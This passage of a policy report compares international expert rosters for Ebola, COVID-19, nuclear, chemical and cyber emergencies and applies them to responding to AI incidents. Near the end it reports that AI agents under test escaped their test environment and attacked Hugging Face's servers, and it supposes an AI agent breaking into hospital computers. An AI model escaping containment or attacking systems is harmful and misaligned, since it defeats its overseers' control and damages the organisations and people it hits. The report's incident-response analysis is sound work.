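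Many residents don't trust the response either. Xinhua's *UN, partners continue to support Ebola response in eastern DRC* (2026) reported that protesters set fire to a health facility in the village of Bafwabango on 30 June and that one civilian died. Families have refused safe burials and tests on the dead. Unpaid wages have apparently disrupted the response too, and Hejnu's *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak tops 2400 cases as DRC response faces mounting pressure* lists the non-payment of response staff among the causes. Foreign experts can do little for contact tracers who have stopped work because they haven't been paid.

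Responders are getting ill as well. By 9 August, at least 155 health workers had caught the virus and 45 of them had died. Most foreign patients have survived or are still in treatment, as far as WHO's bulletins record. WHO reports that one person who caught the virus while supporting the response recovered in France, that Germany admitted an American humanitarian worker in July, and that the Netherlands took in a health worker around the start of October. Partners are more likely to lend staff if they know who will evacuate them, so a roster should arrange evacuation in advance.

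The epidemic is an imperfect test of the changes made after 2014, because Bundibugyo virus has no licensed vaccine or treatment. In August, the international group that manages the vaccine stockpile released 70,000 doses of the vaccine used in North Kivu. It set aside 20,000 for a trial to test whether the vaccine works against Bundibugyo, and the rest for health workers and other frontline staff. Without a vaccine, North Kivu's epidemic might have looked more like this one.

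Uganda is a useful comparison because it faced the same virus without a vaccine. It had recorded only 20 confirmed cases and two confirmed deaths by late August. Its national teams were ready and could reach every contact, and most of the patients had come from across the border, so investigators knew where to start. Although Uganda had the easier problem, its experience suggests that Bundibugyo virus can be stopped where a government can find and isolate patients, and that the conditions in Ituri matter more than a lack of knowledge about the disease.

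### Advising a response and running one

Advisers can add skill to a working response, but they can't replace one. On 17 August, Congolese teams had 24,332 contacts to check. If one tracer can visit 20 people a day, which is optimistic where roads are bad and some areas are unsafe, that takes about 1,200 tracers, before counting supervisors, drivers and days off. GOARN sent 895 experts to West Africa in two years. Even if all of them had arrived in Ituri on the same day and spoken the local languages, there would have been too few to check these contacts.

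A single good adviser might still have a large effect on those 1,200 tracers. An epidemiologist who notices that teams are listing relatives but not fellow patients at a clinic could change whom all of them look for. But this advice would help very little if the tracers couldn't act on it because they lacked pay, transport or a safe road.

WHO reached a similar view in August, when it wrote that "expansion of response capacity alone is not yet translating consistently into transmission control". It wanted a faster response that communities would accept, with resources concentrated where the virus was spreading.

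The same limit would apply to AI incidents. A few visiting specialists might work out how an AI agent broke into a country's hospital computers, but they couldn't rebuild the computers of several hundred hospitals. The government would need its own technicians or contractors for that, and an organization that promised to do it from a roster would soon run out of people.

Several signs suggest that someone is asking a roster to do too much:

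- The request is for numbers of staff to fill shifts, and nobody can name the local official or team whom each expert will advise.
- Experts spend most of their time on routine work, such as entering data or visiting contacts, because local staff are absent or unpaid.
- Managers keep extending missions or asking for replacements, with no date by which local staff will take over. In a long emergency some of this is normal, but after a few rotations the posts probably need permanent staff.
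- The team shrinks because missions are ending, while the incident is still going on. This happened in Guinea in May 2014.
- Specialist capacity stands idle while the problem grows somewhere else, as with the Congolese laboratories in August 2026.
- Experts can't reach the places where the harm is happening, and have to work from the capital or another country.
- The roster's staff are negotiating with armed groups, paying local workers or running supply lines, none of which they have the authority or the budget to do.

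One of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation, but if several appear together, the roster's manager should tell the government and WHO, or whichever body coordinates the response, that the response needs an organisation with its own staff, money and transport. This is much easier to say if the mission's terms already name the organisation that would take over. The manager should keep the remaining experts for work only they can do.

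## COVID-19, closed borders and help from a distance

GOARN sent far fewer experts for COVID-19 than the 895 it had sent to West Africa for Ebola. Between January 2020 and early May 2023, it deployed 249 experts to 46 countries and areas for the pandemic, according to *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues, 2024). COVID-19 was a much larger emergency, but it struck the countries that supply experts as well as those that receive them.

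### Why pooling fails when everyone needs help

A network like GOARN works a little like insurance, because members can easily help one another as long as they don't all need help at once. Suppose each of 20 countries can spare five experts in normal times, and a country with an outbreak needs ten more than it has. If one country has an outbreak, the other 19 can offer 95 people for ten posts. If all 20 have outbreaks, they need 200 more people and can offer none. Recruiting another 20 members wouldn't solve this problem, because if they had outbreaks too, the shortage would double.

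China's response in Wuhan shows how well pooling staff can work when a crisis stays in one place. By late February 2020, more than 40,000 health workers from other parts of China had gone there to help, according to the WHO-China Joint Mission (2020), a group of 25 experts who toured the country that month. That is about 11 times the number of experts GOARN deployed worldwide in its first 24 years. Most of China had few cases at the time, so its hospitals could spare staff, who didn't have to cross a national border.

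The rest of the world soon had no such unaffected region to draw on. Between March and May 2020, 12 countries asked CDC for help with their rapid response teams and emergency operations. *Addressing Operational Challenges Faced by COVID-19 Public Health Rapid Response Teams* (Anantharam, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) lists a shortage of available responders first among the difficulties.

Britain's rapid support team had trouble too, although its members' main job is to deploy. The *UK-PHRST end-point evaluation (final report)* (2021) by Itad, a consultancy that the team had hired, describes overstretched staff at high risk of burnout. The team had reservists for busy periods but struggled to get hold of them, presumably because many were occupied with the epidemic at home.

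GOARN still found people to deploy, but they were often less experienced because senior experts who would normally have gone abroad had to work on their own countries' responses. Salmon and colleagues report that GOARN sent some people with minimal international experience. Many other candidates didn't meet the minimum requirements. Some focal points also needed persuading that missions were still possible.

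### Eighty-nine missions in the Western Pacific

The most detailed figures cover missions to and within WHO's Western Pacific Region. Salmon and colleagues took them from GOARN's database and added comments from debriefings with returning experts. Loi, GOARN's operations manager, was a co-author, so the paper is partly a self-assessment.

| | COVID-19 missions to and within the Western Pacific |
|---|---|
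| Period | 1 January 2020 to 5 May 2023 |
| People | 72 experts on 89 missions |
| Lenders | 34 partners, 16 of them in the region |
| Destinations | Papua New Guinea 29, Philippines 22, China 19, nine other countries and areas 19 |
| Missions by year | 35 in 2020, 30 in 2021, 24 in 2022 |
| Length | 8 to 139 days, with a median of 36 |
| Total time in the field | 4,558 days |

Countries most often asked for help with epidemiology and surveillance, data management, laboratory work, and infection prevention and control. The total time averages out to fewer than four experts in the field per day, in a region of 1.9 billion people. Even that average overstates the help with day-to-day response, because the 19 missions to China were assignments to two joint investigation teams, one in February 2020 and one in early 2021.

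GOARN made 24 deployments to the region in the first quarter of 2020 and only two in the second. Borders closed that spring, partners were keeping their staff at home, and some island states had no cases to request help with. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the drop, and Salmon and colleagues don't say how many requests went unfilled.

Cancelled flights, late visas and frequent changes to countries' testing and vaccination requirements disrupted the missions that did go ahead. Sometimes a selected expert tested positive just before leaving. Quarantine made short missions inefficient, because two weeks of isolation would use up half of a four-week stay.

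Missions became longer during the pandemic, averaging 51 days compared with GOARN's long-run average of 33. This helped experts earn the trust of their local colleagues, but it ruled out people who couldn't leave their jobs for that long. Employers were also less able to spare staff at the time.

Salmon and Effler also count 89 COVID-19 deployments in their 2025 analysis, but the matching totals are a coincidence. Their table lists 39 deployments within the region, 47 into it from elsewhere and three out of it, including one for vaccination work in Africa. The earlier study's definition leaves out missions to other regions, so only 86 of these deployments fit it, and the two analyses differ by three missions.

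Both place the longest mission in Papua New Guinea, but it lasted 139 days in the 2024 study and 191 in the 2025 analysis. Salmon and Effler checked for duplicate records caused by overlapping deployments. Merging two records for one expert would lower the count and lengthen the mission, which might explain both differences, but this is a guess. The difference of three missions doesn't affect any conclusion here.

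### Work that experts could do from home

GOARN's data for the region include just one remote adviser. When flights became easier to find, two experts travelled to the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, and a senior colleague with long field experience advised them remotely. Remote advice seems a sensible way to use someone whose employer won't release them for six weeks, and Salmon and colleagues recommend using it more often.

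The British team provides much better evidence, because it recalled all its staff from abroad in March 2020 and had to continue its work remotely, with no contingency plan for doing so. *UK PHRST End Point Evaluation Annexes* (2021), published with Itad's report, includes a case study of this remote work. The case study is based on interviews with the team and its partners, so it can show what they found useful but not whether fewer people fell ill.

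Data analysis worked best from a distance. Three epidemiologists and a data scientist worked remotely for WHO's office in Cox's Bazar, the district of Bangladesh with huge camps for Rohingya refugees, and the data scientist later went there too. They helped design the surveillance system, automated the regular reports and built a dashboard. One member recalled seeing from the weekly totals that the camps were testing too few people, and questioning why nobody had reported any deaths. Field staff had little time to look for such patterns, and an analyst could see them just as well from London as from the camp.

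A WHO interviewee said the British team had contributed far more than any other organisation supporting the office. But the team had already worked in the camps on diphtheria and cholera, and knew the people there. Even so, one remote expert lost a lot of time at the start working out what a remote deployment involved.

Writing guidance also works well remotely, especially when many countries can use the same document. Four members of the team had gone to support Africa CDC in early March and continued from home after the recall. They worked with Africa CDC to produce guidelines and tools for its member states. The social scientist stayed involved for several months, much longer than the team's usual six weeks. The same experts could advise on several countries in a week, which would be impossible if they had to travel.

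Training had more mixed results. The team put a general COVID-19 course online and ran webinars, which could reach far more people than a classroom. But staff felt they had to take part in too many webinars, given what the webinars achieved. Front-line health workers and laboratory technicians still needed practical training.

Modelling an epidemic should be as easy to do remotely as other data analysis, since a modeller mostly needs data and a computer. The epidemiologists who studied SARS by teleconference in 2003 did similar work. However, the British case study has no example of remote modelling. A modeller abroad also still depends on someone local to explain sudden changes in the numbers.

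Remote work doesn't solve the problem of many countries needing help at once. An epidemiologist running her own city's response has little time for another country's, even if she doesn't have to travel. But remote work lets her give a few hours a week when she couldn't give six weeks, which may explain why two thirds of the partners surveyed by Parry and colleagues were interested in it. Members of the British team saw a significant risk of burnout in working across time zones and on several projects at once.

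### Work that needed a visit

Kiribati, a remote Pacific island state, had kept its borders closed for nearly two years when a chartered flight brought in 54 people in January 2022. All had been vaccinated, tested and quarantined in Fiji, but 36 tested positive on arrival, and the virus was soon spreading in the community. The government's strict entry rules were therefore reasonable, even though they made it harder to bring in help.

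Kiribati's health ministry asked for infection prevention specialists on 1 February. Laurie, Leong and colleagues (2024) recount in *One response* that a GOARN expert and four specialists from other organisations left for Kiribati on a chartered flight on 12 February. Eleven days is fairly quick for a country with closed borders, and the ministry's help with entry seems to have made it possible.

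The specialists inspected the two main hospitals and found infectious patients mixed with others, staff using protective equipment incorrectly, and equipment poorly cleaned between patients. They helped set up separate treatment areas and a daily system for supplying masks and gowns. They also showed staff how to put on and take off protective equipment, with local colleagues translating. A remote adviser could have sent the instructions but would have struggled to see who was following them.

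At the airport and seaports, workers told the visiting specialists that they were overheating and fainting in heavy coveralls. The specialists had them switch to lighter gowns and goggles. A stock list would have shown that the workers had protective clothing, but not that it was causing these problems.

Laurie and colleagues credit the mission with preventing infections in health facilities. They describe changes that are plausible ways to do this, but they give no infection rates from before and after the mission, so the size of the effect is unknown.

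Laboratory work also usually needs a visit. Two British microbiologists went to Cox's Bazar in August and September 2020, trained two laboratory officials and then kept advising the laboratory's manager by WhatsApp. They could support a laboratory in the Philippines remotely because they already knew it. But the team checked testing machines in Sudan from Britain in real time, so some laboratory tasks can be done remotely if someone on site can operate the equipment.

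It is harder to build trust remotely than to maintain it that way. Interviewees in Itad's evaluation broadly agreed that remote work depended on earlier contact in person. They found it difficult to form new partnerships or work out a country's needs entirely online, and local offices outside the capital often lacked reliable internet.

Humanitarian workers describe the same problem. In iMMAP's *Tackling humanitarian crises from home*, Abdoul Karim Sow, an information specialist working from Dakar, says he can't do his job without data and sometimes has to persuade people to share it, which he finds easier in their offices than by email. If a roster relies only on remote experts, they may have the skills to analyse the data but be unable to get it.

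The British team, UK-PHRST, increasingly combined in-person and remote support. It sent two epidemiologists and two laboratory experts to The Gambia to help expand testing and contact tracing, and they continued to help remotely after returning home. Itad recommended keeping this mixture after the pandemic.

### Nine days in China

Experts can visit a country and still not see what they need. The WHO-China Joint Mission took place from 16 to 24 February 2020, by agreement with the Chinese government. Of its 25 members, 13 worked for institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The team split up to visit hospitals, laboratories and communities in several provinces, and submitted its report four days after the mission ended.

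The report was useful to countries that had few or no cases. It described the symptoms of 55,924 confirmed patients and how the virus spread within households. It also gave an idea of the work involved in containing the virus, since Wuhan had more than 1,800 contact-tracing teams of at least five people each. The mission urged other countries to prepare immediately to find and isolate cases.

Critics objected mainly to the terms of the visit. The New York Times' *In Hunt for Virus Source, W.H.O. Let China Take Charge* (2020) reported that WHO had agreed beforehand not to examine China's early response or begin investigating the animal source of the virus. WHO's emergency committee had advised that the mission should support work on the source. The original plan didn't include Wuhan. After members argued that the mission wouldn't be credible without it, three Chinese and three international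 experts went there for about a day. They visited two hospitals but not the market linked to many early cases.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, called the result "an absolute whitewash" but thought WHO couldn't have negotiated anything better. WHO replied that the mission's purpose had been to understand the outbreak so that other countries could prepare. That fairly describes what the mission achieved, and refusing China's terms might have meant no report at all. WHO's staff were privately frustrated by how little data China was sharing. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced 'Considerable Frustration' With China's Delays* cites experts who thought public praise was probably WHO's only way to secure access.

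WHO's secrecy is harder to defend. The New York Times reported that when US health officials asked a scientist back from the mission about the virus's origins, the scientist referred them to the mission's terms of reference, which they had never seen. WHO also repeatedly declined to show governments the terms of its later work on the origins. An organisation that accepts restrictions on a visit should at least publish them, so that nobody assumes a question was settled when the team never examined it.

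### Regional reserves and agreements made in advance

The pandemic suggests that roster designers should keep a reserve of experts in each region and agree on remote work in advance.

A reserve must consist of people whose governments have agreed not to recall them. Otherwise it will disappear in a general emergency, as the British reservists largely did. The roster would probably have to pay for these posts. Even a small reserve would matter, because five more people in the field throughout the pandemic would have more than doubled GOARN's average presence in the Western Pacific.

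Experts from the same region usually have shorter journeys and may need fewer visas, and there is some evidence that regions can supply them. *How effective are international deployments in strengthening low- and middle-income countries* (Nzegwu, Haque and colleagues, 2026) examines missions to 28 African states between 2020 and 2023. The deployed experts who took part in the study were based in 25 countries, all in Africa except Britain.

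In their survey of 304 people, the odds of reporting a lasting benefit were about four times as high for missions that respondents considered timely. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 15, and people who liked a mission may also remember it as prompt. The researchers were also studying the missions of their own organisations, the British team and Africa CDC. Even so, late missions are probably less useful than timely ones.

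Closed borders can keep out even nearby experts, so states should agree in advance on how to admit them, including rules for quarantine and chartered flights.

An agreement on remote work should name a local counterpart and specify what data the expert may see and which secure channel they will use. The expert should visit at least once beforehand, and both sides should practise. Remote experts may be able to do more in an AI incident than in an outbreak because the evidence is digital, but they need permission to see it.

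## How nuclear, chemical and cyber response teams are arranged differently

GOARN can't act in a country whose government doesn't want help, can't require employers to release experts, and doesn't admit private companies. Governments have dealt with similar problems differently in three other fields. A treaty on nuclear accidents sets out in advance how states share costs and liability. The UN can investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack even if the request comes from a country other than the one where it happened. For cyberattacks, the European Union pays private firms to be available.

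### Nuclear accidents: terms agreed in advance

Besides carrying out inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coordinates help after nuclear accidents. It does this under a separate treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention needed the consent of only three states to come into force, so willing states didn't have to wait for the others, and it took effect in February 1987.

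Any party to the convention can ask for help, even if the accident began outside its territory. It can ask another state directly or go through the IAEA. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it can refuse.

The convention also requires parties to tell the IAEA, as far as they are able, which experts and equipment they could lend. The IAEA keeps these offers in its Response and Assistance Network (RANET). According to the network's manual, IAEA (2018), RANET grew out of an earlier network founded in 2000, the same year as GOARN. Problems with the first design discouraged states from joining, and states agreed on a new one in 2005. By March 2024, 43 countries had registered, according to Gulf Today (2024). That is about a quarter of the IAEA's members.

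Only governments can register, but they may list companies and other bodies alongside their own agencies. The United Arab Emirates' entry includes two hospitals and the company that operates its nuclear power plant. The government must certify that the resources of any private body it lists are suitable. An AI roster could include developers' engineers in the same way. If their employer had built the system that caused the incident, however, they would have a conflict of interest that certification wouldn't remove, so the affected state should be able to turn them down.

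Registered states have to keep their entries up to date and make sure their experts are trained, fit to travel and willing to go. They can ask the IAEA to review what they have registered, and the IAEA removes anything that turns out not to be ready. GOARN mostly finds out who is available only after it sends a request.

The IAEA also shares RANET requests more narrowly than GOARN does, passing each one only to states that have registered the needed capability or that the affected state has named. This makes a leak like GOARN's in 2018 less likely, so the method would suit an AI incident in which the request itself reveals a weakness.

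Before a mission starts, the IAEA, the affected state and the assisting states sign an assistance action plan. It sets out the tasks, the team, the expected dates, the finances and the rules on confidentiality. The affected state promises the team "unfettered access" to the people, places and information it needs. If the state doesn't comply with the plan, the IAEA can end the mission. Simple advice doesn't need a plan, so an expert can answer an urgent question while officials are still negotiating a plan for further help.

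The access clause is stronger than anything in GOARN's usual terms. It can work because the damaged equipment and exposed workers are normally in the country that asks for help, whereas a foreign AI developer's records would be elsewhere.

### Who pays, and who is liable

States may offer help under the convention for free or ask for reimbursement. When deciding, they must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities, among other things. The IAEA may pay a mission's initial costs, and states can use the action plan to agree on the remaining costs.

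Visiting experts whom the host has accepted are immune from arrest and legal proceedings over their official work. The host can't tax them on that work or seize their equipment, but they must still obey local law and stay out of the country's internal affairs.

The liability rules favour the helpers. If a visiting engineer accidentally ruins machinery while decontaminating a factory and the owner sues, the government that asked for help must handle the claim and protect the engineer and the assisting state from the cost. It must also pay compensation if the engineer dies or is injured during the mission. The exception is wilful misconduct by the person who caused the harm.

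Without rules on liability and immunity, a careful employer might refuse to lend anyone for dangerous work. An AI responder who disconnects a hospital's computers to stop an attack could also do expensive damage. But the default rules may be too generous, since they protect even a grossly negligent expert. The convention lets states opt out of the protection for gross negligence, or out of all the liability and immunity rules, so a team has to check its host's exceptions before it travels.

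Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. The team leader normally writes a first report within a week, and the IAEA produces a fuller one within 60 days. Both reports go to the states involved, and the IAEA publishes a version only if those states agree. This confidentiality should make governments more willing to ask for help, but it may also keep other countries from ever learning about an embarrassing failure.

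### Small teams in Peru and Liberia

Peru used the convention three times for one accident. Late on 11 January 2012, three workers in the district of Chilca began using a radioactive source to check pipe welds. They didn't notice that it had stuck in a tube outside its shielding. Their employer took three days to tell Peru's nuclear regulator, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Chilca* (2018).

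Peru reported the accident to the IAEA on 19 January and asked for help the next day. Two French medical experts and an IAEA team leader reached Lima on 22 January. One expert returned to France a day later with biological samples so a laboratory there could help determine the workers' radiation doses. The other two left on 26 January.

The worst-affected worker needed specialised treatment abroad. Peru asked for it on 1 February, a French military hospital offered it on 2 February, and the United States offered money on 3 February. An action plan that took effect that day divided the expenses among the IAEA, France, Peru and the United States. The patient arrived in France on 6 February.

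His injuries later worsened again, and Peru made a third request on 18 May 2013. This time it took 33 days to get an offer, and Chile then treated him without charge. The delay may partly reflect a less urgent need, but the same treaty applied to both requests. Agreeing on terms in advance saves time only after someone has offered to help.

Liberia's case was even smaller. In May 2024, staff at the main hospital in Monrovia found an unidentified radioactive source in a maintenance room. The IAEA reports that a two-person team arrived on 21 May and had secured the source by the next day. The hospital stayed open. Liberia hadn't yet joined the convention, but the IAEA's policy is to help any state that needs it. Liberia joined later that year. An AI roster could attract members in the same way, by helping states before asking them to join.

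These missions were fast and useful, but they involved only five people in total. The team in Liberia also seems to have consisted of the IAEA's own specialists, so that mission is weak evidence that states will lend theirs.

RANET has not yet been used in a major reactor accident. Japan didn't ask for assistance under the convention after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. The IAEA later added reactor experts to the kinds of help that states can register.

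In June 2025, Romania hosted a 36-hour simulation of a severe accident at its Cernavodă power plant. Field teams from eight other countries practised measuring radiation there, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). Such an exercise can show that the teams' methods are compatible, but not whether governments would send them into real danger.

Some governments also need equipment more than people. The IAEA reports that, between the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine and July 2025, it coordinated shipments to the country worth more than €19 million, including technical equipment and medical supplies. The agency is now revising RANET's manual, partly because of recent requests for equipment. The designers of an AI roster should ask likely users whether they would need computing power or software as well as experts.

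### Chemical and biological weapons: investigations that other states can request

The UN Secretary-General can investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use. This procedure, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, rests on a 1987 General Assembly resolution. Any UN member may ask for an investigation if it has sufficiently convincing evidence, according to the German peace research institute PRIF (2026). The Secretary-General decides whether to start one and doesn't need the Security Council's approval, so a permanent member can't veto an investigation of an ally.

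One country can therefore trigger an investigation of events in another, which is impossible under GOARN. This is closer to inspection than assistance, because the team checks whether someone has used a banned weapon. The Secretary-General can start an investigation over a government's objections, but the resolution doesn't give the team a right to enter the country without permission, so the experts may be unable to reach the site.

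UN member states nominate experts and laboratories in advance. In July 2026, the roster had 649 qualified experts and 102 analytical laboratories, according to *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The office maintains the roster and is responsible for keeping the Mechanism ready. Its recent work has focused on biological attacks, which no other international body can investigate, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

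The Mechanism has no standing team. Governments fund much of the training through voluntary contributions, and the experts work for their usual employers between missions. On a mission, they have the immunities that a 1946 convention gives to people working for the UN. They report to the Secretary-General, who passes their findings to member states.

### Syria in 2013

The Mechanism's hardest test began on 19 March 2013, when an apparent chemical attack killed people in Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The Syrian government blamed rebels and the next day asked the UN to investigate. Britain and France soon asked the UN to investigate other alleged attacks. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wanted the investigation to cover several of them, but Syria wanted the team to visit only Khan al-Assal.

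After months of negotiations, the team reached Damascus on 18 August with Syria's permission to visit three sites. By then five months had passed since the first attack, and much of the physical evidence was probably gone.

Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The investigators were already in the city, but they needed Syria's permission and a local ceasefire to enter Ghouta. They entered the first affected area on 26 August, after snipers had fired on their convoy. They took samples from the ground and from survivors, and on 16 September the UN published their finding that the rockets had carried sarin.

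The team made a second visit from 25 to 29 September, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *UN Secretary-General speaks at the General Assembly* (2013). The team's final report in December concluded that chemical weapons had probably been used in five of the seven attacks it investigated, according to Reuters' *U.N. confirms chemical arms were used repeatedly in Syria* (2013). The team never reached Khan al-Assal. It found credible information about the attack there but couldn't confirm it with its own samples.

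The experts' mandate was to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, without saying who. This probably helped them get into Syria, since neither side had to admit a team that might formally blame it. But the September report included the direction some of the rockets had come from, and outside analysts used this to argue that government forces had fired them. Others disputed the analysts' calculations. An AI team with a similarly narrow mandate should expect people to use its technical findings to assign blame.

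The investigation in Syria tested the Mechanism's legal powers more than its roster of hundreds of experts nominated by governments. Sellström, Cairns and Barbeschi signed the final report, *United Nations Mission to Investigate Allegations of the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), as the head of the mission and the heads of its two components. One component came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs its own inspectors, and the other from WHO. The experts on the roster may be just as capable, but the investigation didn't depend on them.

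### Cyberattacks: private firms under contract

Private companies have much of the world's expertise in cyberattacks, and the EU has decided to buy it. The Cyber Solidarity Act, a regulation in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. It consists of incident response services from security companies that meet set standards of competence, integrity and protection of sensitive information. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve for the European Commission.

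National cyber authorities and incident response teams in the EU can ask the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for help, as can the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Neighbouring countries can ask too if their agreements with the EU provide for it. A hospital has to go through its national authority. The authority must explain what it has already done about the incident, which should discourage governments from using the reserve as a substitute for their own teams.

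ENISA has to answer a request within 48 hours. The regulation gives it criteria for choosing among simultaneous requests, including the severity of each incident and the importance of the organisations affected. GOARN had no comparable way of rationing experts when COVID-19 hit most countries at once.

In August 2025, the Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run the reserve for three years. Spread evenly over the 27 member states, that would be about €440,000 per country per year, enough to pay specialists to contain an attack and begin the recovery, but not to rebuild a large government network. The reserve's €12 million a year is still roughly ten times the estimated salary cost of all GOARN's experts in an average year, both because guaranteed availability is expensive and because security specialists charge high fees.

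The regulation sensibly reduces the risk of paying for people who aren't needed. If a government doesn't use services that the EU has booked in advance, it can convert them into preparation, such as testing its systems for weaknesses. Responders on an AI roster could similarly run exercises or examine government AI systems in quiet periods.

Contracts also solve the problem of getting employers to release their experts, because a security company earns its income by sending people. But its private clients may be under attack at the same time as the government. The contract has to specify whose emergency comes first and how quickly the company must respond. Otherwise, the government may be paying for responders who are busy with other customers when it needs them.

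Each company makes an agreement with the user that covers liability, and EU rules on confidential information apply. This arrangement doesn't give companies the broad immunity that nuclear responders have. They have less need for it because most requests come from inside the EU, where courts and contracts already work across borders. A global roster couldn't rely on courts and contracts working across borders in the same way.

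The reserve is too new to show whether the model works, although ENISA had experience from a smaller support programme it had run since 2022. Before copying the reserve, a designer should ask ENISA for a list of requests, refusals and arrival times, and find out whether companies kept their promises when their other clients also needed help.

### Costa Rica in 2022: help without a standing arrangement

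Costa Rica had no such reserve to call on when the criminal group Conti attacked its finance ministry in April 2022. The attackers locked computers, stole data and demanded US$10 million, then US$20 million. The government refused to pay. The attacks affected nearly 30 public bodies, and the ministry's tax and customs systems stayed offline until June, so traders had to use paper forms.

President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. On 31 May, another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the country's public hospitals. Staff shut down the digital patient records, and thousands of people missed appointments.

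The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped Costa Rica. Spain supplied software to protect computers against ransomware, and the US government offered a reward of up to US$10 million for information on Conti's leaders. In March 2023, the US government announced US$25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences, including money for a centre to monitor government networks.

Nobody had agreed in advance who should provide what. Each helper chose and paid for what it offered, and legal protection and confidentiality depended on separate arrangements with each one. This can work well for a country like Costa Rica, a stable democracy with close ties to Washington, but a government without such ties might have received very little.

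Outside help also didn't prevent the second major attack, six weeks after the first. No visiting team could secure an entire government's computers in that time, so this is weak evidence against the helpers. But most of the American money came almost a year after the first attack, too late to limit the damage, though it could still prepare the country for future incidents.

The preparation may have helped when ransomware struck Costa Rica's state fuel company in November 2024. American specialists arrived within days, and the company kept selling fuel by processing orders manually. A single case can't show how much the earlier aid contributed, but it does suggest that a foreign team can come quickly when the two governments have already worked together.

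### The four arrangements compared

| | GOARN | RANET | Secretary-General's Mechanism | Cyber assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary network; WHO acts under its constitution and the health regulations | 1986 Assistance Convention | 1987 General Assembly resolution | EU: Cyber Solidarity Act. Costa Rica: separate arrangements |
| Who may ask | Affected state | Any state that needs help | Any UN member | EU: national authorities, EU institutions and some neighbours. Costa Rica: affected state |
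| Who is listed | Non-profit institutions | States' experts and equipment, including certified private resources | Experts and laboratories nominated by states | EU: contracted companies. Costa Rica: no list |
| Who pays | Employers pay salaries; WHO pays travel and living costs | Assisting or affected state, sometimes with IAEA or donor money | No standing mission budget; states fund much of the training | EU: EU budget. Costa Rica: donors and companies |
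| Protection | WHO contract and insurance; limits on sharing information | Immunity, confidentiality and liability rules, with opt-outs | UN immunities; findings go to member states | EU: contracts and confidentiality rules. Costa Rica: varied by helper |
| Example | 895 experts in West Africa, 2014–16 | Three people in Peru two days after its request, 2012 | Seven alleged attacks investigated in Syria, 2013 | Four main helpers after attacks on nearly 30 public bodies, 2022 |

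GOARN's record supports borrowing experts, with some permanent staff to start the work. The network has assembled far more people than the few who went to Peru or Liberia.

RANET's record supports agreeing on costs and liability before an emergency. The best evidence is the second Peruvian request, for which three governments and the IAEA settled the finances within two days. An AI roster could adopt such model terms without waiting for a treaty, although a government might need new legislation to grant immunity from its courts.

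The Syrian case supports both letting other states request an investigation and agreeing on access early. The UN could open the investigation without the Security Council, but it took five months to get the team to Damascus. After an AI incident, a company might delete its logs under its normal retention rules during a delay of even a few days.

The case for paying companies to be on call for cyberattacks is still mostly theoretical. Costa Rica's experience shows why a government might want a guaranteed responder, but not that the EU's contracts will provide one. A new AI roster could test the idea cheaply by contracting a few specialists and calling on them without warning.

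## What technical responders would do in an AI incident

Anyone hiring or borrowing specialists for an AI roster first needs to know what work the specialists would do. The best public example is the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records.

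### Seven tasks

The table lists the work roughly in order, though responders would often do several tasks at once. The last column is a judgement based mainly on the Hugging Face case.

| Task | Skill | Access | Remote? | Best placed to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and model versions | Digital forensics; knowledge of where the system keeps its records | Storage at the developer and the affected organisation | Yes, if local staff make the copies | Developer and affected organisation |
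| Establish whether an AI system was the cause | Forensics; experience of how AI agents behave | Records from both sides | Yes | National cyber team, with AI specialists |
| Reproduce the behaviour safely | AI testing; security of isolated computers | The exact model version, its instructions and its tools | Only over a secure connection | Developer or AI security institute, with outside experts checking |
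| Find affected systems and copies | Network security | Network records, cloud accounts, an inventory of model copies | Mostly | Developer for its own copies, national cyber team for victims |
| Advise on containment | Senior engineering judgement; knowledge of the service at risk | A live view of events and a line to whoever can switch things off | Yes | Developer or affected organisation |
| Restore services | System administration | The damaged computers and clean backups | Partly | Affected organisation and its contractors |
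| Write up the cause | AI testing, forensics, interviewing | All the evidence, and sometimes the training data | Partly | Independent outside experts |

Responders should usually preserve evidence before they contain an incident, because containment can destroy it. Switching off a computer, for example, erases its working memory. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tells responders to make forensic copies, including of model weights, before containment. This is good advice if copying takes a few minutes, but if an agent is still attacking a hospital, someone should cut it off first and accept the loss of evidence.

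A model may respond differently to the same input, so responders can't count on recreating lost records, and incidents are harder to reproduce. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, ten test runs would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, and responders would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should run these tests against imitation targets, on computers cut off from the internet. The Hugging Face agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate, so a visiting team shouldn't improvise the tests in someone else's data centre.

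Outside experts should advise on containment but not order it or carry it out, because they are unlikely to know which hospitals or banks depend on the model. In CoSAI's example of how to divide responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the decision, and lawyers give advice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

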